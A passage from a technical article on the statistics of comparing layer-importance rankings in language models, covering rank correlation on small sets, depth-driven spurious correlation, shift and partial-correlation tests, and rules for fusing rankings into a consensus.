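Each ρ is also based on only four autoencoders, so it can take just 11 values. Chanin describes a correlation of −0.4 between two settings of one benchmark as a stark disagreement, but 9 of the 24 possible orderings give −0.4 or lower. The two means are more informative than the correlation for any single pair.

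Narrowing a set can also raise the correlation. Chanin tested benchmarks on synthetic data with known directions, using five ordinary autoencoders, three deliberately damaged ones and one that was perfect by construction. On one dataset, the correlation between the bias-removal benchmark and true quality was 0.64 across all nine autoencoders and 0.90 across the five ordinary ones. On another dataset, narrowing to the same five lowered it from 0.13 to −0.10. Changes of this size are unsurprising with five items.

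### How little four layers can show

Four layers have 24 possible orderings. One matches the other metric's order exactly and one reverses it, so a correlation of +1 or −1 has a two-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme in either direction if the orderings were random) of 2/24 = 0.083. This is the smallest p-value possible with four layers, so even perfect agreement on four shared layers misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

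| Layers | Possible orderings | Smallest two-sided p-value | ρ needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | None is high enough |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 0.000000004 | 0.59 |

A one-sided test would halve the first p-value to 0.042, but is valid only if the researcher chose the direction beforehand. It wouldn't help in the example, because a researcher testing for agreement would have found a reversal.

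For all 12 layers, ρ = 0.87 has a p-value below 0.001. This p-value is too optimistic when both metrics' scores change smoothly with depth, as is the chance level for overlap.

The result of −1 could still reflect a stable difference between A and B. Testing this requires scoring the layers on several sets of prompts. If A scores layer 8 above layer 10 on nearly every set, and B consistently does the reverse, then the two metrics rank those two layers differently. Four layers can't support a general statement, such as that the metrics pick out the same important layers or that they rank layers in opposite orders.

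### Kendall's τ

Kendall's τ follows the same overall pattern as Spearman's ρ, falling from 0.67 over all 12 layers to −0.07 over the six layers in either metric's top five and −1 over the shared layers. The two coefficients use different scales, so a τ of 0.67 doesn't indicate weaker agreement than a ρ of 0.87. A τ of 0.67 means that the metrics put 55 of the 66 pairs of layers in the same order, whereas ρ has no such simple interpretation.

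In practice, Spearman correlation differs from Kendall's τ mainly because it squares the differences in rank, while τ counts each reversed pair once. Layers 8 and 10 together contribute 25 of the 38 points of disagreement in the example, so they affect ρ much more than the nine layers that move by one place. Kendall's τ is somewhat less sensitive to a single misplaced layer, but it has the same problem with small sets, since four layers have only 24 orderings.

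### Whether rank correlation suits attribution scores

Much of the dispute about rank correlation comes from research on which words matter to a text classifier. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights (the weights a model uses to combine information from different words) correlated poorly with gradient-based scores, and argued that attention weights were therefore not explanations. Other researchers began to treat a higher correlation with established methods as evidence that a new method was better.

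In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested whether established methods agreed with one another. They applied five, including LIME and integrated gradients, to two classifiers on five datasets. The mean τ between methods, excluding pairs in which one was built on the other, was 0.43 for an older recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. By the agreement test, at most one of the five could be close to correct on the transformer. Neely and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed, arguing that a ranking of words captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings may be equally faithful to it. In their view, rank correlation can evaluate a method only when researchers know the true ranking.

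They still saw a use for agreement. Two of their methods, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, approximate the same theoretical quantity, yet their mean τ was only 0.28. This shows that researchers can't use them interchangeably, though it doesn't establish which one is wrong. Testing whether two metrics are interchangeable is also the most sensible use of a cross-check between layer metrics.

In a follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) added that explanations can look alike and still have uncorrelated rankings. For one film-review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but the average τ between them was 0.01. Most words in a sentence have little effect on the classification, and their order can be close to arbitrary. Comparing only the top few words would avoid this, but Neely and colleagues point out that it is hard to choose one cut-off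 for many models and tasks. They recommend asking people whether the explanations match their intuition. Few people have an intuition about whether layer 7 should matter more than layer 9, so this advice is hard to apply to layers, and a convincing explanation can still be wrong about the model.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, used the same agreement test with a different coefficient. They differ most from Neely and colleagues in arguing that a single trained model can have only one importance ranking for a decision, so disagreement means at least one method is unfaithful. This premise seems too strong for layers, because direct contribution and ablation measure different quantities and both can be correct.

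Their argument against rank correlation doesn't depend on that premise. When scores are nearly equal, a tiny change can reorder them, and rank correlation can then show a large disagreement. They illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words scores that rise from 0.01 to 0.06. The second method gives "great" 0.80 and the others scores that fall from 0.06 to 0.01. Both methods give "great" by far the highest score, yet τ is −0.43 and ρ is −0.25. Pearson correlation, calculated on the scores themselves, is 0.99.

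But the 0.99 comes entirely from "great". Without that word, Pearson correlation is −1, because the other six scores are exactly reversed. Similarly, if one layer scored ten times as high as any other under both metrics, Pearson correlation would be close to 1 whatever the remaining layers scored.

Simulations in other fields show the same weakness. In *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, adding one extreme point to 100 pairs of unrelated values raised Pearson correlation, and the increase grew as the point became more extreme. Spearman correlation did not depend on how extreme the point was. *A robust measure of correlation between two genes on a microarray* also reports that outliers seriously affected Pearson correlation and that Spearman correlation was quite resistant. However, many extreme points inflated both coefficients in the first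 simulation, and *Robust Correlation Analyses* found that both could be far from the true correlation when the data contained outliers, although Pearson was the best choice for normally distributed data.

Jukić and colleagues also found that Pearson correlation was consistently higher than τ on their four datasets, and took this as a sign that it estimates agreement better. This is weak evidence, because the two coefficients differ even on ideal data. For normally distributed scores,

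τ = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

so r = 0.66 corresponds to τ = 0.46, and r = 0.31 to τ = 0.20. On a dataset of sentences about films, Jukić and colleagues measured r = 0.66 and τ = 0.52 for a recurrent network, and r = 0.31 and τ = 0.18 for DistilBERT. Most of the gap is what the change of scale would produce anyway. Neely and colleagues had also tried Spearman and Pearson correlation and got results similar to those from τ.

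The choice of coefficient can still change a conclusion. Jukić and colleagues trained some models with a penalty that made the internal vectors for different words less alike, to test whether this would increase agreement. For the recurrent network on film reviews, τ rose from 0.47 to 0.52 while Pearson correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.64.

Spearman correlation is usually a better default than Pearson for comparing layers because the metrics have different units and there is rarely a reason to expect a linear relationship between them. For example, a layer's direct contribution can keep growing after the accuracy lost by removing it has reached its maximum. Pearson correlation is still useful as a second figure because a large gap between the two indicates that a few layers dominate the scores or that many layers are nearly tied. A scatter plot will normally show which.

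### What to report

A single ρ is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which layers it covers. In the example, a researcher could report "ρ = 0.87 over all 12 layers, 0.09 over the six in either top five and −1.00 over the four in both", along with the top-five overlap of 4/5. Readers would then know that the metrics broadly agree about which part of the network matters but disagree about which layer matters most.

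Each value of ρ also needs an interval, which the researcher can get by resampling the prompts. The researcher draws the same number of prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and averages each metric's scores over the draw. Both metrics must use the same draw. The researcher then ranks the layers again and recalculates ρ. After about a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the ρ values form the interval. For the two smaller sets of layers, it is simplest to keep the original layers fixed and report separately how often each layer stays in the top five.

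This interval covers uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Resampling the layers would be harder to justify, because the twelve layers are the entire network rather than a sample.

It also helps to know how consistent each metric's ranking is across different sets of prompts. If metric A's ranking on half of the prompts has a correlation of only 0.6 with its ranking on the other half, then a correlation of 0.6 between A and metric B may reflect noise rather than a difference in what they measure. Some metrics are very stable. When Pang and colleagues calculated cosine similarity for the layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the ranking from a single example had a correlation of 0.938 with the ranking from 1,000 examples, and using 100 examples raised this to 0.999. Changing the definition had a larger effect than using fewer examples, as rankings based on the last token had correlations of 0.92 to 0.93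 with rankings averaged over all tokens. An ablation score based on accuracy may need many more prompts, because each answer is scored only as right or wrong.

Jukić and colleagues found lower agreement on texts that a model had classified correctly throughout training (mean r between 0.24 and 0.34) than on texts where its predictions had varied (0.36 to 0.50). They suggest that the model's output is so flat around easy examples that gradient-based methods get little signal. A prompt set containing only easy cases could therefore understate how well two gradient-based metrics agree on other prompts.

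Stating n, the number of layers, lets readers check the p-value. Pang and colleagues report ρ = −0.82 for Llama-3.2-1B on mathematical reasoning, with a p-value of 0.00000001. That model has 16 layers, for which the standard calculation gives a p-value of about 0.0001. The published value matches a calculation with 32 layers. The correlation is significant either way, but the two p-values differ by a factor of about ten thousand.

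## Correlation that comes from depth alone

The p-value below 0.001 for ρ = 0.87 assumes that if metrics A and B were unrelated, B would be equally likely to rank the twelve layers in any order. Few real metrics meet this assumption, because a depth profile, which plots a metric's scores from the first layer to the last, is usually fairly smooth. In the example, neighbouring layers differ by an average of 1.6 places under A and 2.4 under B, compared with 4.3 for random orderings. Both metrics rank the early layers lowest, peak in the second half of the network and then decline. Two profiles that rise and fall at roughly the same depths will correlate strongly, whatever causes their shapes.

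### Why layers are not independent observations

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers receive nearly the same input and tend to get similar scores. The stream also grows as outputs accumulate, which makes it harder for a late layer to change the stream's direction. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the size of each layer's output relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio was fairly steady over the first half of the network and dropped sharply around the middle. A metric based on cosine similarity can reflect this pattern on any prompt, and gradient sizes can have their own trend with depth.

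Other quantities vary with depth too. In all five models in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), activations at tokens a given distance apart were more similar in deeper layers, although the layer ranking was noisier in the smallest model. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, measured how accurately classifiers could use each layer's activations to detect surface differences between two sets of text. Accuracy peaked in the middle of the network, and it varied across layers by 12.6 to 29.1 percentage points when the two sets came from different periods.

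Several metrics can therefore agree without being separate evidence. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared language models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task). In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2, two measures of similarity between the old and new activations fell steeply in the last layers, while the distance between their averages jumped from below 1 to over 12. The weights also changed most in the top layers. Any two of these measures would probably have a high absolute ρ, mostly because the last few layers differ so much from the rest.

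### Nonsense correlations

Statisticians have known about this problem since 1926, when Udny Yule asked why unrelated time series so often correlate. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical demonstration by the neuroscientist Guido Meijer, who found that 70% of neurons recorded in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Neural activity and prices both drifted slowly, so even a long recording contained only a few independent movements. Two metrics that drift slowly with depth can correlate across layers for the same reason.

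*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* explains the error in the p-value. A test that treats successive measurements as independent underestimates how much the correlation varies by chance, so it finds too many significant results. A rough textbook correction replaces the number of layers, n, with a smaller effective number:

effective n = n × (1 − r_A r_B) / (1 + r_A r_B)

Here r_A and r_B measure how strongly each layer's rank correlates with the next layer's rank under A and B, respectively. They are about 0.77 and 0.68 in the example, so the twelve layers provide about as much evidence as 3.7 independent layers. With so few, even perfect agreement would not reach the 0.05 threshold. Twelve layers are not enough to estimate r_A and r_B well, but the correction shows how much the original p-value overstates the evidence.

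Neuroscientists face a two-dimensional version of this problem when they compare brain maps, because nearby areas tend to be alike. They usually use the spin test, which projects one map onto a sphere, rotates it at random and recalculates its correlation with the other map. Unlike shuffling, rotation keeps neighbouring areas together. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, found that the projection distorts distances, which produced too many false positives when the maps were smooth. In their simulations, discarding roughly the worst three-quarters of the rotations reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5%.

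### A circular-shift test

The equivalent for layers is to shift B's profile along the network and recalculate ρ at each position. Ranks that move past one end reappear at the other. Each shifted profile keeps its hump, so the test checks whether the true alignment gives a higher ρ than other alignments of the same two shapes.

| Shift of B's profile | ρ with A |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| 1 layer earlier | 0.88 |
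| 2 layers earlier | 0.64 |
| 3 layers earlier | 0.27 |
| 4 layers earlier | −0.22 |
| 5 layers earlier | −0.65 |
| 6 layers (either direction) | −0.89 |
| 5 layers later | −0.80 |
| 4 layers later | −0.64 |
| 3 layers later | −0.29 |
| 2 layers later | 0.20 |
| 1 layer later | 0.62 |

The p-value is the share of positions, including the true one, at which ρ is at least as high as observed. Moving B one layer earlier gives ρ = 0.88, so 2 of the 12 positions qualify and p = 2/12 = 0.17. Adedayo (2026), in *fastC-GC and fastC-GC*, uses the same calculation for time series but ignores the sign of the correlation. Ignoring it here would also count the six-layer shift and raise p to 0.25.

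The high ρ is no evidence that A and B agree about particular layers, because giving every layer its neighbour's rank improves the match. The two metrics could still be related, since B peaks two layers later than A and both could be responding to the same computation at slightly different depths.

Shifting a 12-layer profile gives only 12 positions, so p can't be lower than 1/12 = 0.083. Reaching the 0.05 threshold requires at least 20 layers. The positions also aren't independent. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* that a smooth series stays partly aligned after a small shift. They calculated that 100 independent shifts of the loudness of speech would take more than four minutes of recording, because its values stay correlated for about 2.5 seconds in either direction.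 Twelve layers allow only a few independent shifts.

The test also joins the last layer to the first. A's ranks for those layers are 8 and 12, so the join creates a four-place jump, twice the largest difference between layers that are actually adjacent. The problem would be worse for a metric that rises steadily from the first layer to the last.

*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) avoids the join by removing r points from each end of one series and comparing the rest with equally long stretches of the other. If m stretches, including the aligned one, correlate at least as well as the aligned one, then m/(r + 1) can be used like a p-value. With r = 3, layers 4 to 9 of A can be compared with seven stretches of B. The aligned stretch has a ρ of 0.77 and ranks fourth, so the result is 4/4 = 1.

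Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, independently developed an equivalent test. They explain that dividing by the full number of stretches, 2r + 1, would make the test too lenient because consecutive shifts are nearly identical. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires r = 19, which is impossible with 12 layers but leaves 42 layers to compare in an 80-layer network.

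Both versions also need at least one series to be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour is the same at every position. A depth profile isn't stationary if its metric always peaks late in the network. A shift test on layers is therefore best used as a warning. A high p-value shows that smoothness could explain the correlation, but a low one doesn't rule out a depth trend that every metric shares.

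### Partial correlation

Another approach is to remove the effect of depth before comparing the metrics. Partial Spearman correlation does this with three ordinary correlations:

ρ_AB·L = (ρ_AB − ρ_AL × ρ_BL) / √((1 − ρ_AL²)(1 − ρ_BL²))

Here L is the layer number. In the example, ρ_AB = 0.87, ρ_AL = −0.65 and ρ_BL = −0.77. The last two are negative because later layers tend to have better (lower) ranks. The result is 0.76, which would still be significant under the standard calculation (p ≈ 0.007).

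The formula is equivalent to fitting a straight line through each metric's ranks and correlating the residuals. A straight line can't follow a hump, so the shared hump remains in the residuals. Adding the square of the layer number to the fit allows a curve and lowers the correlation to 0.55, with a p-value of about 0.10. More flexible curves would remove more, including real agreement, because the metrics should show a hump if a behaviour depends on a band of middle layers.

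*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests a score meant to predict where steering works. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a layer's activations to change the model's behaviour. Over 130 observations, the score had a ρ of 0.78 with the measured effect of steering, and a partial Pearson correlation of 0.51 after controlling for layer number. The paper acknowledges that its shuffling test ignored the similarity of neighbouring layers, and states that the partial correlation deals with this directly. This claim is too strong, because the control removes only a linear trend and the p-value still treats the 130 observations as independent.

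*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) controls for depth better by giving each layer its own term in the regression. This removes each layer's average across datasets, and therefore any depth pattern the datasets share, whatever its shape. The method requires scores from several datasets, because with only one ranking per metric, twelve layer terms would explain all the variation and leave none to correlate.

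### Studies that tested for a shared cause

Fine-tuning usually changes a network's later activations more than its early ones, but later layers are also closer to the output and receive larger updates. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, asked whether this pattern reflects the model or only the size of the gradients. Billa fine-tuned 15 models in a total of 240 runs and measured the change in activations at seven depths. The change increased towards the output in 189 of the 190 runs with standard training.

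In further runs, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each training step so that all layers' weights changed by the same proportion. This should have removed the slope if gradient size fully explained it. The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases for BERT, OPT and GPT-2, in which the attention block feeds into the MLP block. In Pythia and CodeGen, where the two blocks run in parallel, it stayed clearly positive in only 2 of 8 cases.

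The difference did not persist in larger models. When Billa trained Pythia to predict the next token with equal updates, the slope was zero at 160 million parameters and 0.27 at 1.4 billion. The slope for OPT fell from 0.30 to 0.10 over a similar increase in size. Billa concludes that the profile has several causes, and that how much each contributes depends on the architecture, the training objective and the size of the model.

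The control is informative but imperfect. Equalising the updates greatly amplifies tiny gradients in early layers, and Billa suggests that the resulting noise explains why the slope vanished for some objectives. A slope that survives is also ambiguous, because activations at a given depth include the effects of every earlier layer, so changes can build up towards the output even if all layers change equally. In a cross-check, a metric based on change during fine-tuning and one based on gradient size could therefore agree simply because both rise towards the output.

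The same difficulty arises when the observations are whole models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested four metrics of how similarly a model represents different languages. They compared each metric with cross-lingual transfer, which is how well a model performs in other languages after fine-tuning on English. The 21 models came from only five families, and members of a family share much of their design and training data.

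| Metric | What it measures | ρ with transfer | ρ with model size held fixed | p when shuffled within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | Whether a token's nearest neighbours include other languages | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| ANC | Whether single neurons respond alike to translations | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | Whether tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
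| CKA | Whether the overall pattern of similarities matches | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Holding model size fixed left ANC's correlation at 0.84. But when the transfer scores were shuffled only among models of the same family, 40% of the shuffles matched or beat the observed correlation. Most of ANC's association therefore came from differences between families. The partial correlation did not reveal this because it controlled for size, which was not the main thing family members had in common. Holmström and colleagues note that their effective sample is closer to five than to 21, so a high p-value within families may also reflect a lack of data.

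A similar test for layers shuffles B's ranks only within the first four, middle four and last four layers. ρ still averages 0.65, which is the part that comes from broad position in the network. About 2% of these shuffles reach 0.87. This is weaker evidence than the original p-value suggested, and even the 2% figure overstates the evidence, because shuffling destroys the smoothness within each group.

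### Comparisons with another task and an untrained network

Rearranging layers always distorts something, so it is usually better to compare real profiles that should not match. The simplest way is to calculate A on the original task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and B on an unrelated task, such as arithmetic. If ρ is still about 0.87, the original agreement reflects the network's general depth pattern rather than the behaviour. Geirnaert and colleagues prefer the equivalent method in their field, comparing a brain recording with real speech from a different part of the story.

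With many tasks, the researcher can compare matched pairs (both metrics on one task) with mismatched pairs (each metric on a different task). Mismatched pairs may have a fairly high correlation for good reasons, since different tasks can rely on the same layers, so the important quantity is how much higher the correlation is for matched pairs. The tasks should also have similar kinds of answers. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) warns that two collections of text can seem to depend on different layers only because they contain different mixes of the tokens being predicted. Repeating the experiment doesn't expose this error, because the mixes stay the same.

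Another option is to shuffle the data. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) looks for the earliest layer at which a classifier can identify the parts of a protein that line a pocket. It shuffles the labels within each protein and uses the same shuffle at every layer, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring layers. Its simulations showed that even three successive layers above the threshold could easily be a false positive, so it requires five. For a cross-check, the researcher could shuffle which answers go with which prompts, recalculate both metrics on the shuffled set and repeat this a few hundred times. The number of layers then no longer limits the p-value, though ablation may require too much compute.

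An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much correlation the architecture produces by itself. Its accuracy stays at chance whichever layer is removed, so an ablation score should use loss or logit difference instead. A low correlation in the untrained network rules out only the architecture as the cause. Training also creates depth patterns unrelated to the behaviour under study, and only the comparison with other tasks can reveal those.

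Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison with a different trained model. For each layer, they measured how similar its activations were to those of neighbouring layers, and how much a fine-tuned model's loss rose when they restored that layer and its neighbours to their earlier weights. Across five models and five datasets, ρ ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. Both measures cover several neighbouring layers at once, which smooths the profiles and makes strong chance correlations more likely. However, ρ was only −0.31 to 0.15 in the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has the same architecture as one of the five models. Neither the architecture nor the overlapping windows easily explains that difference.

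The 25 correlations still provide much less evidence than 25 independent ones would. For a given model, the rankings of layers by loss on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.61 to 0.87 with one another. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that which layers are important depends on the model rather than the data. If so, a second metric that found the same layers would confirm something about the model but very little about any one task.

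## Combining two rankings into a consensus

If two metrics agree well enough, a researcher can merge their rankings and work down a single list. Metrics A and B both rank layers 7 to 10 highly but in opposite orders, so the merged order of those four layers depends on the merging rule.

### The fusion rules

The simplest rule orders the layers by average rank. This gives the same order as the Borda count, an election method in which voters give each candidate one point for every candidate they rank lower. Layer 8 ranks first under A and fifth under B, so its average is 3.0. Layers 7, 9 and 10 all average 2.5 and tie for first place. Ties like this are common with only two rankings, and the 12 layers in the example have only seven different averages.

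Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) gives more weight to the top places. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced it for merging lists of search results. Each item's score is

RRF score = Σ 1 / (k + rank)

where the sum runs over the rankings and k is a constant. For the six highest layers, the results are:

| Layer | Rank under A | Rank under B | Average rank | RRF, k = 60 | RRF, k = 1 |
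|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.03202 | 0.700 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.03200 | 0.583 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.03200 | 0.583 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.03178 | 0.667 |
| 11 | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 0.03078 | 0.343 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.03054 | 0.310 |

Layer 8 comes fourth with k = 60 and second with k = 1. The switch happens between k = 4 and k = 5. With k = 60, first place scores 1/61 and twelfth place scores 1/72, a ratio of only 1.18, so the rule behaves almost like the average rank. With k = 1, the ratio is 6.5, and layer 8's first place under A makes up for its fifth place under B.

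RRF also breaks the three-way tie in favour of layer 10. When two layers have the same average rank, RRF gives a higher score to the one whose ranks differ more (1 and 4 rather than 2 and 3). This is an odd property for a consensus, because greater disagreement between the metrics raises the layer's score.

Cormack and colleagues chose k = 60 in a pilot that merged 30 search rankings, and said that the exact value was not critical. Their measure of search quality was 0.207 with k = 0, 0.215 with k = 60 and 0.210 with k = 500, while the best single ranking scored 0.202. The constant limits the influence of one eccentric system that puts a poor result first. One such system matters little among 30 rankings, but with two rankings each metric has half the weight. The lists were also much longer than 12 items. In a list of 1,000 documents, first place with k = 60 adds 17 times as much to the combined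 score as last place.

Search engineers still use 60 as the default RRF constant, as *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) does for a question-answering system, but there is no reason to copy it for twelve layers. RRF also doesn't always beat the average rank. *Aggregating Neighbor Embedding Projection and Rank-Based Manifold Learning for Image Retrieval* (2026) merges two rankings of images and finds that the Borda count often does best, although the differences depend on how the system represents the images.

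A stricter rule keeps only the layers in the top N of both rankings. With N = 5, this intersection is the shared set, layers 7 to 10. The researcher can't fix its size in advance, since N = 5 gives four layers and N = 6 gives six. A layer is in the intersection if the worse of its two ranks is N or better, so the rule amounts to ranking layers by their worse rank. Layers 7 and 9 then tie for first place, followed by layer 10 and layer 8.

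The opposite rule selects the layers that only one metric ranks in its top N. With N = 5, these are layer 6 for A and layer 11 for B. Researchers can investigate these disagreements and test whether such layers matter as much as the ones both metrics rank highly.

### Why two metrics cannot form a majority

Condorcet methods, another family of election methods, compare candidates in pairs and rank the one most voters prefer higher. With two voters, every pair is either unanimous or tied. A and B tie on 11 of the 66 pairs of layers, including all six pairs among layers 7 to 10, so the vote can't order the layers that matter most. It also ties layers 8 and 11, because B ranks layer 11 one place higher, although the average rank clearly puts layer 8 first.

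A third metric would break the ties, but its ranking alone would determine the order of all 11 of those pairs. If it were closely related to A, it would mostly reproduce A's order. Three metrics can also produce a cycle, in which most of them rank layer 7 above layer 8, layer 8 above layer 9, and layer 9 above layer 7.

RRF outperformed a Condorcet method in every comparison Cormack and colleagues made on search results. They suggest that under the Condorcet method a majority of weak preferences can overrule a much stronger one, whereas under RRF one or two systems can lift an item by ranking it very highly.

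### What averaging hides

Layer 8 would also average 3.0 if both metrics ranked it third. A layer ranked first by one metric and last by the other would average 6.5, the same as a layer ranked sixth and seventh. Agreement and disagreement between the metrics call for different follow-up work, so the gap between the two ranks is worth printing next to the average. In the example, the gap is 4 for layer 8, 3 for layer 10, 2 for layer 11 and 1 for every other layer.

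A consensus can also look well supported simply because it contains both metrics. If A and B have a correlation of ρ, each one's correlation with their average is

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

In the example, the correlation between the consensus and the metrics that went into it is 0.97. Even two unrelated metrics would each have a correlation of about 0.71 with their average, so a high correlation here is not evidence that the consensus is right.

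### When averaging improves a ranking

Suppose that each metric's rank for a component equals a true rank plus an error, that the errors of both metrics have variance σ², and that the errors have a correlation of c. The error of the average then has variance

σ² × (1 + c) / 2

If metrics A and B have equal error variance, averaging them halves it when their errors are unrelated (c = 0), cuts it by a tenth when c = 0.8, and leaves it unchanged when their errors are identical. If the errors are unrelated but B's error variance is more than three times A's, the average is less accurate than A alone.

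This reasoning assumes that both metrics estimate the same quantity. Direct contribution and ablation measure different quantities, so the average of their rankings is a sensible order in which to examine layers, but not a better estimate of either quantity.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested averaging on circuits in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They scored a network's edges, the connections between its components. The main measure, from the MIB benchmark, is how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains when only the highest-scoring edges are kept, over a range of circuit sizes. Higher is better, and scores can exceed 1 because a circuit's preference for the right answer can be stronger than the full model's.

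| Method | Mean score over three model–task pairs |
|---|---|
| Best single variant of attribution patching | 1.59 |
| Average of three variants | 1.59 |
| Edge pruning, started from the best variant's scores | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 |

Averaging three closely related methods did not improve the score overall. It helped on two of the pairs, but on multiple-choice questions the score fell from 1.15 to 0.79. Adding edge pruning, which uses training to choose which edges to keep, raised the mean to 1.83. Edge pruning alone scored 1.75, so it accounted for most of that gain. On a second measure, how closely the circuit matches the full model's behaviour, no ensemble had a better mean than the best single variant.

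Mondorf and colleagues averaged raw scores because the three variants all estimate the effect of activation patching. They also tried using the lowest score for each edge, which corresponds to an intersection, and the highest, which corresponds to a union, but the mean worked best. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the competition's organisers, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), consider ensembles a promising direction. The evidence is still thin because it covers only three model–task pairs.

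### Using scores or weights instead of plain ranks

Merging by rank can go wrong when many scores are zero. *WISCA* (Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés, 2025) compared several fusion rules on six artificial datasets where the input features that determined the answer were known. Averaging each feature's position in the rankings worked in only a few cases. Some methods gave many features a score of zero, so those features' positions depended on how the software sorted ties. Giving tied features their average rank would have avoided at least that problem. The paper's proposed rule rescales every method's scores to between 0 and 1 and gives more weight to explanations of confident predictions. It found all the relevant features in four of the six datasets.

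A researcher could also give more weight to the better metric. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) merged the rankings from three methods that explain individual predictions, weighting each method by its scores for simplicity, stability and faithfulness to the model. They mainly wanted the merged explanation never to be the worst on any criterion. It usually wasn't, but it was rarely the best on all three, and on one credit dataset it had the worst average rank for faithfulness. They tested only five to ten predictions per dataset, and few of the differences in faithfulness were statistically significant.

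Metric weights chosen in one setting may not suit another. Duan, Li and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on image classifiers in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* and found that the ranking of the methods changed markedly with the model, the dataset and the test. With two metrics and no reliable evidence about which is better, equal weights are safer.

### Testing a consensus by removing neurons

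*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed tests of a consensus ranking inside language models. The ranked components are neuron rows, each of which is the set of weights in a matrix that produces one number in the output. Setting a row to zero removes that number. LLaMA-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million rows in its attention and MLP blocks.

They ranked the rows by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), by integrated gradients (IG) and by the average of the two ranks. They compared these rankings with random scores and three simpler metrics: the size of a row's weights; Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input; and mean activation, the average size of a row's output. They calculated the data-dependent scores on 128 short passages from Wikipedia. They then removed the rows that each metric ranked least important,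 without retraining, and measured the model's perplexity on other passages. Removing the rows that a good metric ranks lowest should raise perplexity only slightly. A perplexity of 66 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 66 equally likely tokens.

With 30% of rows removed, the perplexities were:

| Model | No rows removed | LRP | IG | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
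| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 830 | 98 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 724 | 229 | 187 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 514 | 135 | 141 |

The consensus did the least damage in four of the five models and nearly matched IG in the fifth. The simpler metrics did far worse. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing 30% of rows gave a perplexity of about 140,000 when the rows were chosen by mean activation, 360,000 when chosen by Wanda and 762,000 when chosen at random.

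Even with the consensus, the average accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B on eight benchmarks fell from 67% to 39%, about the same as with IG (38%). With 20% of rows removed, accuracy was higher with IG than with the consensus (48% against 43%), although perplexity was lower with the consensus.

The advantage also depends on how many rows the researcher removes. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, removing 10% of rows gave a perplexity of 34 using the LRP ranking, 26 using IG and 257 using the consensus. An average can do worse than both of the rankings it combines because it can select components that neither metric selected. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, about a tenth of the rows in the consensus's lowest 10% were in neither metric's lowest 10%. On Gemma-3-12B, removing 10% of rows by Wanda or mean activation did no measurable damage, while removing them by the consensus raised perplexity from 19 to 46.

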